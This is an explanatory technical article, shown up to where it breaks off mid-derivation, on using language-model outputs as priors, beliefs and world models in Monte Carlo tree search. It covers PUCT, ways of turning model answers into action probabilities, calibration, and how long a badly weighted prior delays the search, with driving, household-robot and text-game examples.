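# Language-model outputs as priors for tree search in sequential decisions, and how their errors carry over

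## Background: tree search and what a language model can add to it

Monte Carlo tree search is a family of planning algorithms that choose an action by simulating many possible futures and averaging their outcomes. It became famous through Go-playing programs, and researchers have since applied it to household robots, text adventures and automated driving. The number of possible futures multiplies with every step a planner looks ahead, so no planner can simulate them all. Most modern versions therefore start with an action prior, which assigns a probability to each available action and directs early simulations towards the more likely candidates. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can supply this prior without any training on the task. It can also supply a bad prior, and how much harm that does depends on how the search uses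 it.

### A driving problem with five actions

A car in a middle lane of a four-lane highway is travelling at 24 metres per second and closing on a slower van. Once a second, its planner picks one of five actions: keep speed, faster, slower, left or right. Research on language models and driving often uses Farama Foundation's *Highway*, a simulator with a task of this kind. The actions are deliberately coarse. Each one only changes a target lane or speed, as the Farama Foundation documentation explains, and conventional controllers handle the steering and throttle.

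The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: positions, speeds and lanes of all the vehicles. The transition is the rule, often partly random, that turns a state and an action into the next state. After each step the planner receives a reward, a single number. In the simulator's default settings the reward rises with speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, the car earns something extra for driving on the right, and a collision costs 1. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the planner wants a policy with a high return, meaning the sum of rewards over time:

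r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a collision ten seconds away counts about 90% as much as a collision now. At γ = 0.9, it counts about 35% as much, so the planner may choose a faster action that leads to the collision.

Part of the state may be hidden. A motorcycle could be riding in front of the van, out of sight, or the driver in the left lane could be about to accelerate. The planner then has only observations, so it needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each state consistent with them. Such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process.

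*C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that chooses among five actions, looks ten steps ahead and runs 50 simulations per decision. Five options at each of ten steps make 9,765,625 possible sequences, even without counting what other drivers might do, so the choice of which 50 simulations to run matters a great deal.

### The four phases

The search grows a tree whose root is the current state. Each branch is an action, and each node is the state reached by a sequence of actions. Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that a typical search runs 1,000 to 10,000 simulations. Each simulation has four phases.

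In selection, the planner starts at the root and moves down the tree, picking each action by a fixed rule, until it reaches a state the tree does not yet cover. Expansion adds a new node there, usually just one. The choice of node can use knowledge about driving. In *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (2025), expansion slightly favours staying in lane right after a lane change and otherwise picks an action at random.

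Simulation then estimates how good the new node is. The classic method, which Cui and colleagues use, takes random actions until the episode ends or reaches a depth limit, then adds up the discounted rewards. Other programs use a trained value function instead. The evaluator is whatever produces the estimate. In the last phase, backing up, the planner carries the resulting return back along the path to the root and updates the statistics of every action on that path.

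Those statistics are few. The visit count n(a) records how many simulations have tried action a at a node, and N records how many have passed through the node altogether. The value estimate Q(a) is the average of the returns that followed a. After each new return R the planner raises n(a) by one and then updates the average:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + (R − Q(a)) / n(a)

Suppose three simulations have begun with "left" and returned 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6, the last because of a collision. Then n(left) = 3 and Q(left) = 0.3, so one crash in three simulations lowers the average sharply. If instead forty-nine of fifty simulations return 0.8 and one crashes and returns −1, the average is 0.76, and "left" still scores higher than a harmless alternative worth 0.75. Averaging makes the search robust against noisy simulations, but it also gives rare disasters little weight unless the reward function penalizes them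 heavily enough.

When the budget runs out, the planner picks an action using the visit counts and the averages Q(a). Plaat recommends the most visited action over the one with the highest average, since a high average may come from a few lucky runs. Some planners still take the action with the highest Q(a). The choice changes how much the prior influences the decision, because the prior affects visit counts more directly than averages.

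### UCT and PUCT

The selection rule has to divide simulations between actions that have looked good so far and actions the tree has little evidence about. Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. In Plaat's example, one machine pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1 and another pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. The second is worth twice as much per pull on average, but someone who pulls it fifty times has about a 90% chance of winning nothing. By the same arithmetic, a manoeuvre that ends in a crash once in 500 runs will usually produce no crashes in fifty.

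Kocsis and Szepesvári adapted a bandit rule to trees in 2006. Their rule, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·√(ln N / n(a))

The term Q(a) favours actions that have worked well so far. The square-root term is a bonus that shrinks each time the planner tries a and grows slowly while the planner tries other actions. Because ln N grows without bound, every action is eventually tried again, which let Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that in games the estimates converge to the values of perfect play. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. According to Plaat, small values suit small budgets, and larger budgets allow more exploration.

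UCT does not rank actions it has not tried. When n(a) = 0, the bonus is infinite, so the planner tries each action once before the formula applies, as the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes. This takes few simulations with five driving actions. But a household robot that could pick up, open or walk to any of several hundred objects may use all its available simulations on the first round, and each new node requires another round.

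PUCT, the rule in AlphaGo and its successors, brings in the action prior P(a). It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) has the same role as before. P(a) scales the bonus, so an action with a prior of 0.5 gets ten times the bonus of an equally untried action with a prior of 0.05. The factor √N raises all the bonuses as the search goes on, and 1 + n(a) shrinks an action's bonus as the planner tries it more often. The added 1 keeps the bonus finite for untried actions, so the planner may never try some of them. On the first pass N is zero, so every bonus is zero and the program has to break the tie some other way. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, point out that "prior" here has nothing to do with Bayesian statistics. P(a) is a fixed weight on the bonus and is not updated by Bayes' theorem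 as returns come in.

A snapshot of the driving problem after 16 simulations, with invented numbers and c = 1, shows how far the two rules can differ:

| Action | P(a) | n(a) | Q(a) | PUCT score | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep speed | 0.30 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.36 |
| faster | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 1.48 |
| slower | 0.05 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2.37 |
| left | 0.50 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.23 |
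| right | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.87 |

"Slower" has the best average so far, from a single simulation, and UCT would select it next. PUCT instead selects "left", which has a worse average and already has seven visits, because the prior gives it half the probability. This saves a simulation if the prior is sound, but delays detection of the error if it is wrong. How long that delay can last depends on the simulation budget and on P(slower).

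### Where a prior comes from

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion in 2015, learned its prior from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it through self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original made the better prior inside the search. They suggested this was because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. A prior has to leave some probability on the alternatives, so a stronger player does not necessarily make a better prior. They therefore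 kept the human-trained network as AlphaGo's prior and used self-play to train its value function.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned without human games. It started from a random network, ran 800 simulations per move, and trained the network's move probabilities to match the share of search visits each move received. The improved prior made the next search stronger, which gave a better training target. This cycle repeated over 44 million games in chess and 21 million in Go. It requires exact rules, so that simulated play follows the real game, and an indisputable result at the end of each game.

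Driving can partly meet those conditions. *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (2019) describes a network, trained in simulated highway traffic, that guides a tree search over nearly the same five actions. The search changed lanes much less often with the network than without it. But the quality of the simulated traffic limits the quality of the training, and many tasks have neither a suitable simulator nor an archive of expert decisions.

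A pretrained language model is attractive for those tasks because its training text contains a great deal about everyday activities such as driving a car or tidying a kitchen. *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Zhao, Lee and Hsu, 2023) tested this in a simulated household with hundreds of objects, where a robot had to put things in their places. Plain UCT search failed every task. On the hardest tasks, new combinations of three errands in a familiar apartment, the language model GPT-3.5 succeeded 5.4% of the time without search and 33.6% of the time when it guided a search. A smaller model that the researchers trained on 10,000 expert demonstrations succeeded 2.3% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5's prompt examples came from only 200 demonstrations. Removing only the action prior from the planner reduced success to zero on all the tasks they retested.

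### Four jobs for a language model

In the household task, GPT-3.5 supplied the initial belief as well as the action prior. Zhao and colleagues asked it repeatedly where an apple or a strawberry might be, and they started each simulation from a state sampled from its answers. In the driving example, a language model used this way would estimate the probability that someone is riding unseen in front of the van.

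A language model can also serve as the world model, which predicts what follows an action, such as whether the driver behind will brake if the car moves left now, or as the evaluator, which scores descriptions of simulated outcomes. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system called RAP in which a single language model proposes the steps, predicts their results and supplies the rewards. On a block-stacking puzzle, RAP with a 33-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4 reasoning step by step without search.

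Researchers disagree about which of these jobs suit a language model. In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue that learning to predict the next word is poor preparation for predicting the next state. Their system uses the language model only for the action prior at the root and leaves everything deeper in the tree to a world model trained on the task. When they used a language model as the world model in a text-based detective game, scores stagnated at a low level, though they ran each failed variant only once. A result from Zhao and colleagues favors using a language model as the world model. GPT-3.5 planned air routes more accurately when it only listed the direct flights out of each city and a search algorithm joined them up than when it named the whole route itself. They suggest that a language model does better at whichever job has the shorter complete description, and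 a list of direct flights is far shorter than a table of best routes between all pairs of cities. It seems right that the answer depends on the task, but this gives little guidance for traffic, where neither description is short.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey search methods for language models in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* and find that tree search helps most when the final result can be checked reliably, for example by a numeric checker in mathematics or unit tests in programming. A language model acting as judge does not guarantee a reliable check.

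For safety, it matters which part of the planner the language model supplies. An action prior influences which actions the planner simulates, while the belief, the world model and the evaluator produce the returns that it averages into Q(a). Suppose the language model strongly favours "left" while a fast car is coming up in the left lane. If the language model supplies only the prior and the world model is accurate, the simulated lane changes end in collisions, Q(left) drops, and the search moves on to other actions. If the language model is instead the world model and wrongly predicts that the car will brake, every simulation of "left" goes well. More simulations then only make the planner more certain of a false value, and nothing inside the search can reveal the mistake.

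The household experiments partly support this. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the language model's belief about where things were with a uniform one, success on simple tasks in the familiar apartment fell from 91.4% to 3.2%. They explain that the world model determines the Q value, so a wrong model sends the search to irrelevant places. But most of the full system's failures came from the action prior, which suggested impossible actions or repeatedly opening and closing a microwave door. Although search can in principle correct such errors, they still do damage if the search budget runs out first.

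### Measuring the distance between two policies

Both the language model's prior and the policy that comes out of the search are probability distributions over the same actions. The usual measure of how far apart two such distributions lie is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a)·ln( p(a) / q(a) )

with the sum running over all actions. It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

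Reduce the driving problem to two actions, "left" and "slower". The language model's prior is P = (0.99, 0.01), and the search, having found the two about equally good, arrives at π = (0.5, 0.5). Then

KL(π‖P) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61

KL(P‖π) = 0.99·ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.68 − 0.04 ≈ 0.64

For the same two distributions, KL(π‖P) is 1.61 and KL(P‖π) is 0.64, because each weights the logarithms by its first distribution. KL(π‖P) gives half its weight to "slower", the action to which the language model gave almost no probability, and it grows without limit as P(slower) approaches zero. KL(P‖π) gives that action very little weight, and with π fixed at one half for each action it can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. A designer who penalises a planner for departing from its language model therefore has to choose between them. With KL(π‖P), the penalty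 is infinite if the planner gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the language model, however good the search finds that action to be.

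## Turning a language model's answers into action probabilities

To measure how far a planner departs from its language model, we need a probability P(a) for each action a. But a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. One common way to get P(a) is to look up how much probability the model gives to the wording of each permitted action. Another is to have the model answer several times and count how often it chooses each action. The two methods can produce very different priors from the same model in the same situation.

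### Scoring each permitted action

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, scored actions by their wording for an agent in a simulated kitchen. The prompt describes what the agent can see and ends with words such as "the next step is to". The program then attaches each permitted action in turn, for example "pick up the tomato", and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

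P_text(a) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₖ are the tokens of the phrase, and every probability also depends on the prompt. Dividing each result by the sum over all permitted actions gives a prior whose probabilities sum to one. The agent can never pick an impossible action, since the program only scores possible ones. But the model has to process every permitted action at every decision, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

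A phrase's score is the product of its token probabilities, each below one, so long phrases tend to score lower than short ones. Suppose the model gives "brake" a probability of 0.2 as a single token, and gives the five words of "move into the left lane" probabilities of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, whose product is 0.16. If these are the only two actions, the prior is 55% for braking and 45% for moving left. A common correction averages the log probabilities of each phrase's tokens and exponentiates the result. The scores become 0.20 and 0.70, and this change in scoring alone raises the prior for moving left to 78%.

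Tan and colleagues found that averaging over tokens overcorrects for length. In their kitchen tasks, "chop" consists of the tokens "ch" and "op". The first usually gets a probability of 0 to 20%, but after "ch" the second gets 90 to 99%, so averaging over tokens unfairly favors words that split into several tokens. They averaged over words instead, and used these probabilities as the starting policy when training LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two kitchen tasks and two household tasks. The model learned the best policy on all four tasks with word averaging. Without any length correction, its performance dropped suddenly during training on three of them.

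Small changes in wording also affect action probabilities. Leaving out the article, as in "pick up tomato", makes the probability of "tomato" extremely low, because well-edited text rarely omits the article. Repeating a noun in the description of the situation raises the probability of actions that contain it, and Tan and colleagues recommend using this to promote preferred actions. A prior obtained this way partly reflects the prompt writer's opinion. In traffic, a description that mentions the left lane three times could raise P(left) whether or not the lane is free.

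Synonyms cause a further distortion. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list. This leaves "whirlpool bath" with so little that it can score below "puddle". Their correction divides the probability of each phrase by its probability after a neutral prompt, so a phrase scores well if the question makes it much more likely than usual. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions. But no single correction is best on every task. On a third set, which asks for the best continuation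 of a text, this one lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while length averaging raised it to 77.2%.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that synonyms outside the answer list cannot change which option wins if the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, where only the winner counts. In PUCT, every action's bonus depends on its P(a), so distorted probabilities can still affect the search when the ranking is right.

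Numbering the permitted actions and asking the model for a number avoids most of these problems, because the answers are equally short and have no synonyms. *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2025) used this method with GPT-3.5, which reports the log-probabilities of its 20 most likely tokens. Any action missing from that list was given a log-probability of −10. The paper then divided all the values by a temperature of 5 and applied the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total. This temperature flattens the prior considerably. Even if the model is almost certain of one action and all the others are missing from the list, that action gets only e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of each alternative. With the five driving actions, it would get 65% and the others 9% each.

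### Counting votes

Not every model provides token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues could not obtain them from GPT-3.5 for their household planner in 2023, so they randomly sampled several answers to the same question. The simplest version of this method uses each action's share of the answers as its prior probability. The driving planner C-TRAIL also counts the model's answers as votes.

Suppose a language model answers five times about the slow van ahead, four times with "left" and once with "keep speed". The table shows the resulting prior without smoothing and with two kinds of smoothing:

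| Action | Votes | No smoothing | 10% uniform mixture | One extra vote each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep speed | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| faster | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| slower | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| left | 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| right | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Without smoothing, "slower" has a prior of zero, so its PUCT bonus stays at zero however many simulations the planner runs, and the planner may never try it. Five answers are weak evidence for ruling out an action. If the model would answer "slower" 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that none of five answers mentions it.

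The uniform mixture replaces each vote share v(a) with

P(a) = ε/|A| + (1 − ε)·v(a)

where |A| is the number of permitted actions and ε, here 0.1, is the weight of the uniform part. The other method adds one imaginary vote for every action. "Slower" gets five times as much probability from the extra vote as from the mixture, and neither figure reflects anything the model knows about the road. The designer is deciding how much to distrust an absence of votes. Asking fifty times would cut the chance of missing a 10% answer to about 0.5%, at ten times the cost. It would not help with a model that gives nearly the same answer every time, and Zhao and colleagues added a uniform part because they found that the sampled actions could vary very little.

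### Matching free text to permitted actions

A sampled answer may read "ease over to the left when there is a gap", which the planner has to translate into one of its five actions. This is usually done with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. This method works well for harmless differences in wording. For example, Zhao and colleagues used it to match "the kitchen table" to the simulator's name "kitchentable".

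Embedding similarity handles opposites badly. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains that embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "hot" and "cold" can look as similar as true synonyms. Negation causes the same problem. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences that differ by two unimportant words have a similarity of 0.96, and after one of them is negated, the similarity is 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and ignores negation. This is a serious weakness for a driving planner, because "left" and "right" share a topic, as do "faster" and "slower", and the planner could count "do not move left" as support for moving left.

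Instead of assigning each answer to its closest action, Zhao and colleagues add up similarities:

P(a) = ε/|A| + (1 − ε)·softmax( Σᵢ cos(αᵢ, a) − η )

Here αᵢ is the first action named in the i-th answer, the sum runs over all the answers, and η is the average of these sums over the permitted actions. Subtracting η does not change the result, because a softmax gives the same output when all its inputs shift by the same amount.

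Summing the similarities also smooths the prior, but it gives the extra probability to actions with similar descriptions, which may have quite different consequences. In the five-vote example, if "left" and "right" have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair of different actions has 0.5, the sums are 4.5 for "left", 4.1 for "right", 3.0 for "keep speed" and 2.5 for each of the other two. Before the uniform part is added, the softmax gives "left" 46%, "right" 31% and "keep speed" 10%. "Right" received no votes, but its prior is three times that of "keep speed", which received one.

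### LLM-MCTS, an early complete system

LLM-MCTS, the household planner that Zhao and colleagues built from these parts, controls a robot in a simulated apartment called VirtualHome. The robot can move, pick up, place, open and close things. It sees only the room it is in and the contents of open containers, and it gets instructions such as "put one apple on the kitchen table". It receives a reward only when everything is in the right place.

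The program asks GPT-3.5 repeatedly where each object might be, and sets each location's initial probability in proportion to how often the answers mention it. Locations that no answer mentions get a probability of at least 0.001, so a wrong guess cannot rule out the true location. When the robot looks in a location and does not find the object, that location's probability drops to zero and the others rise in proportion.

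GPT-3.5 also provides the action prior. The prompt contains the goal, the current observation, the actions so far and some similar tasks that an expert program has solved, and the model outputs a plan. Only the first step of each plan counts towards the prior. PUCT uses the prior throughout the tree, and random actions complete each simulation. After 100 simulations, the robot takes the action with the highest value estimate.

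The test set had 800 tasks. A run counted as a success if the robot finished within 30 steps, and a typical task needs at most 15. Some tasks combined an object and a destination that occurred together in the expert data, and others used new pairings or joined two or three errands in a new way. The table gives success rates in percent, in the apartment from the expert data and in an unfamiliar one:

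| Task | GPT-3.5 alone, familiar | With search, familiar | GPT-3.5 alone, unfamiliar | With search, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one known errand | 83.4 | 91.4 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| known pair of errands | 47.0 | 71.2 | 43.3 | 71.9 |
| one new errand | 74.3 | 88.1 | 67.8 | 79.3 |
| new pair of errands | 48.2 | 72.6 | 54.0 | 70.4 |
| new set of three errands | 5.4 | 33.6 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

Plain UCT search, which had neither the prior nor the belief, scored 0% in every row. On single known errands, the eight-point advantage of search over GPT-3.5 alone is about as large as the statistical uncertainty (the standard errors are 6.8 and 3.3 points). On three-part tasks, the advantage is much larger than the uncertainty. Search helps most on long tasks, because a policy that acts without looking ahead has more chances to make mistakes and no means of correcting them.

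Removing only the action prior cut success to 0%, probably because 100 simulations can explore little of a search over hundreds of objects. With five driving actions, the drop would probably be much smaller. The belief mattered almost as much, since success fell to 3.2% with a uniform belief, but it did not have to be perfect. On single known errands, a robot that could see everything scored 94.0%, barely above the full system's 91.4%. GPT-3.5's guesses about locations were evidently good enough, but the simulator made guessing easier by placing objects according to its own common-sense distribution. The belief would be less useful in a home where objects are kept in unusual places, such as apples in a wardrobe.

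Zhao and colleagues attributed most failures to policy errors, but they also found errors in the world model and in the translation of suggestions into permitted actions. One failed run combined a policy error with a translation error. The task was to put a fork on the coffee table, and GPT-3.5 suggested walking to the fork although the robot had not seen one. The closest permitted action by cosine similarity was walking to the knife, so the robot repeatedly walked to the knife. When no simulation reaches the goal, every value estimate is zero, so the search has no evidence against such a suggestion. In another run, a wrong belief about the apple's location led the robot to search the living room and the bedroom before the kitchen.

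With this method, one decision on a simple task took 68 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for GPT-3.5 alone, mainly because the program calls the model many times during the search. That delay may be acceptable for tidying a kitchen, but a car that chooses an action every second would need a much faster way to get action probabilities from the model.

### Priors that change during the search

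In LLM-MCTS, a language model that makes bad suggestions in one simulation makes the same suggestions in the next. Shi and colleagues changed this in MC-DML, a planner that plays text adventures. When a simulated game ends in failure, GPT-3.5 reads a log of it and writes one sentence of advice. In later simulations from the same position, the prompt includes at most three of these sentences, along with the latest action and the observations before and after it. The prior therefore changes in response to the search's results without further training of the model.

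In the game Zork1, written advice changed both the priors and the value estimates. The player can open a trapdoor, which earns points at once but leads down into the dark, where the player dies. Taking a lantern first earns nothing but makes further progress possible. "Open trapdoor" fits the scene well, and without the advice GPT-3.5 gave it a high prior. After many simulations, its value estimate was 13.02, just above 12.66 for the lantern, so the planner chose the trapdoor. With advice such as "Ensure you have a light source before entering dark areas", the prior was 0.22 for the lantern and 0.16 for the trapdoor. Despite this small difference, the lantern received 252 visits and the trapdoor 21, and their value estimates moved to 14.26 and 4.41. The prior affects value estimates as well as visit counts because it also guides choices deeper in the tree, which determine the returns the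 planner averages.

Shi and colleagues tested MC-DML on nine games and averaged its scores over three runs. In Zork1 it scored 48.7 points, while GPT-3.5 playing without search scored 0 and a planner that had trained its own prior over four rounds of search and learning scored 38.2. In Deephome the three scored 67, 1 and 28.6 respectively. In Ludicorp, however, MC-DML scored 19.7 and MC-LAVE-RL, another trained planner, scored 22.8. These scores are not high in absolute terms, since a perfect game of Zork1 earns 350 points.

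Without the written advice, MC-DML scored 38.3 in Zork1, almost the same as the planner with the trained prior. A language model with no further training therefore supplied a prior about as useful as one learned from four rounds of play, and the advice accounts for the rest of the lead. In the game Ztuu, most of the lead came instead from looking further ahead when no reward was in sight. MC-DML scored 23.7 points there against 7 for MC-LAVE-RL, but only 7.8 with a fixed search depth.

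A more radical approach is not to ask the model for weights. *Behavior Tree Generation with LLM-MCTS-BT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses search to design behaviour trees, which are branching control programs for robots. At each node the language model proposes a few changes to the program, and a rule much like UCT chooses among them without a prior. The resulting programs completed 82.5% of 40 simulated household tasks when the model had full information about the surroundings and 75% when it did not. The best alternative, a single prompt with expert guidance, completed 70% and 65%, or five and four fewer tasks. The language model also rated the programs during the search, so the results do not isolate the effect of the proposals. Leaving an option off the model's short list works like giving it a prior of zero, because the search cannot try that option no matter how evenly it tries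 the others.

### Why a likely sentence is not always a good action

All of these readouts start from the probability of a text, but a planner needs to know which action leads to a high return. Xiong and colleagues note that linguistic likelihood "is not equivalent to environment return". The two often agree, since people write a great deal about sensible behaviour, but they differ when the situation has unusual rules. In the kitchen that Tan and colleagues used, a cutting board holds one item at a time, but a language model may keep proposing to put the lettuce next to the tomato, as a cook would in most kitchens.

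The probability a language model gives an action can also differ from the probability that the action is right because people write about only some of what happens. Holtzman and colleagues note that language models learn what people are likely to write, and people tend to leave out what is too ordinary to mention. Hardly anyone records that a driver stayed in lane at the same speed for another second, although this is usually the right thing to do on a highway. People write more often about overtaking and emergency braking. Dividing an action's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt removes only the part of this bias that does not depend on the situation.

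### What calibration would mean for an action prior

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. An action prior would likewise be calibrated if actions with P(a) = 0.7 were the best available 70% of the time. PUCT doesn't require calibration, because it uses P(a) only as a weight. But with a calibrated prior, P(slower) = 0.02 would mean that ignoring "slower" carries a 2% risk of missing the best action, and a designer could set the smoothing from measurements instead of guessing.

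The best evidence on whether language models are calibrated comes from question answering. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. This is the same procedure as counting votes for actions. In over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The researchers suggest that this is because training on text penalises miscalibration. If answers with 70% of the votes were right only 60% of the time, the model could predict text better by lowering their probability. Training should find this easy improvement, provided the model can predict the distribution of its own answers.

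Both conditions often fail in practice. Most planners use models trained further to follow instructions and please users, and such models were often overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, the one trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the preferred one, was clearly worse calibrated than the other two. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, since the model cannot predict its answer before working it out. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but received only a modest share of the votes. If these results carry over to actions, a chat model's votes will tend to be too concentrated, and adding reasoning could make them more accurate but their proportions less meaningful as probabilities.

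A planner can also ask the model to state its probabilities. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared this with repeated sampling and found that the better method depends on the model. Sampling gave better calibrated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini. For the newer GPT-5.4-nano, sampling produced more overconfidence, and the stated probabilities were closer to the truth. A designer who changes the language model should therefore compare the two methods again.

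Even good calibration would leave two gaps. First, a calibrated prior can be uninformative. If "slower" is the best action in 5% of all highway situations, a prior that always gives it 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate when to slow down. Second, Nakkiran and colleagues mainly measured calibration for the most common answer, whereas a planner is most at risk from low-ranked actions. Checking calibration for those actions takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 cases in which a calibrated prior gives an action 2%, that action would be best in only about 20, and the check would require establishing the best action in all 1,000, for example by running a much longer search.

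## How the prior steers the search, and how long a wrong prior lasts

Suppose the language model gives "slower" a probability of 1%, but slowing down is the best action. PUCT's bonus for an untried action keeps growing, so the planner will eventually try slowing down, and the formula shows how long that takes.

### The wait for the first try

Reduce the choice to two actions, with P(left) = 0.99 and P(slower) = 0.01. Every simulation so far has begun with "left" and returned about the same, so n(left) = N. The planner has no returns for "slower" and uses a default value in place of Q(slower). Let Δ be the lead of Q(left) over this default. PUCT tries "slower" once

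c·P(slower)·√N > Δ + c·P(left)·√N / (1 + N)

The last term is the remaining bonus for "left", which is small after many simulations. Without it, the wait is

N ≈ (Δ / (c·P))²

where P is the prior of the untried action. With P = 0.01, Δ = 0.5 and c = 1, this gives 2,500 simulations, and the exact rule gives about 2,700. Halving the prior makes the wait roughly four times as long.

A planner with 50 simulations per decision, like C-TRAIL, makes its last selection when N = 49. With the same Δ and c, it never tries an action whose prior is below about 0.09. The limit is 0.06 for LLM-MCTS, with 100 simulations, and 0.019 for AlphaZero, with 800. The choice of smoothing for the votes can therefore determine whether the planner tries an action at all. In the five-vote example, mixing in 10% of a uniform prior gave "slower" a probability of 0.02, so the planner would first try it after about 700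 simulations. Adding one extra vote per action gave it 0.10, so the planner would first try it within 50.

### The default value of an untried action

The wait also depends on the default value, which the programmer has to choose. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and Q(left) is 0.5, the exact rule gives these waits for an action with a 1% prior:

| Default value | Simulations before the first try |
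|---|---|
| 0 (worst possible) | 2,700 |
| 0.25 | 810 |
| 0.5 (same as "left") | 100 |
| 1 (best possible) | 1 |

AlphaZero's default is zero on this scale, according to *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022). The version described in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill and colleagues) uses the lowest value found anywhere in the tree. An optimistic default would remove most of the wait, but the planner would then try nearly every action at every new node, which is why plain UCT failed in the household with hundreds of objects.

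Some newer programs change the default during the search. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model write and revise search programs, which they tested on more than 400 games. In zero-sum games, their most consistent program sets the default to

0.5 − √(1 − P(a))·(0.1 + 0.4·N/(100 + N))

For an action with a 1% prior, this starts at 0.40, falls to 0.20 after 100 simulations and then approaches zero, so unlikely actions have their best chance early on. Another program uses the visit-weighted average value of the actions already tried.

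If an action's prior is exactly zero, the planner tries it only when the scores of all other actions fall below the zero-prior action's default value. This is very unlikely when the default is the worst value in the tree.

Because of Δ, PUCT recovers faster from a prior that favours a bad action than from one that favours an acceptable action over a much better one. If the language model favours "left" and the simulated lane changes end in collisions, Q(left) falls towards the default, Δ shrinks, and the planner soon tries other actions. If "left" is merely acceptable, Δ stays large and a much better action can remain untried.

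### From the first try to the decision

Suppose the planner first tries "slower" after 2,700 simulations and gets a return of 1. PUCT then sends almost every simulation to "slower". A planner that picks the action with the highest Q(a) can switch immediately, though based on a single simulation. A planner that picks the most visited action, as Plaat recommends, needs about 2,700 more simulations before "slower" overtakes "left".

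The first try may also, by bad luck, return only the default value. The divisor 1 + n(a) then rises from one to two, which halves the bonus. The second try comes after about 10,000 simulations in total, and the third after about 22,500.

Errors at several depths can multiply the delay. Suppose the best plan is to slow down twice and then change lanes, and the language model gives "slower" 1% both times. If slowing down once looks no better than the default, PUCT rarely returns to it: after N simulations it has tried it roughly c·P·√N/Δ times. The node behind that first step needs (Δ/(c·P))² visits of its own before the planner tries the second. Together this requires about

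N ≈ (Δ / (c·P))⁶

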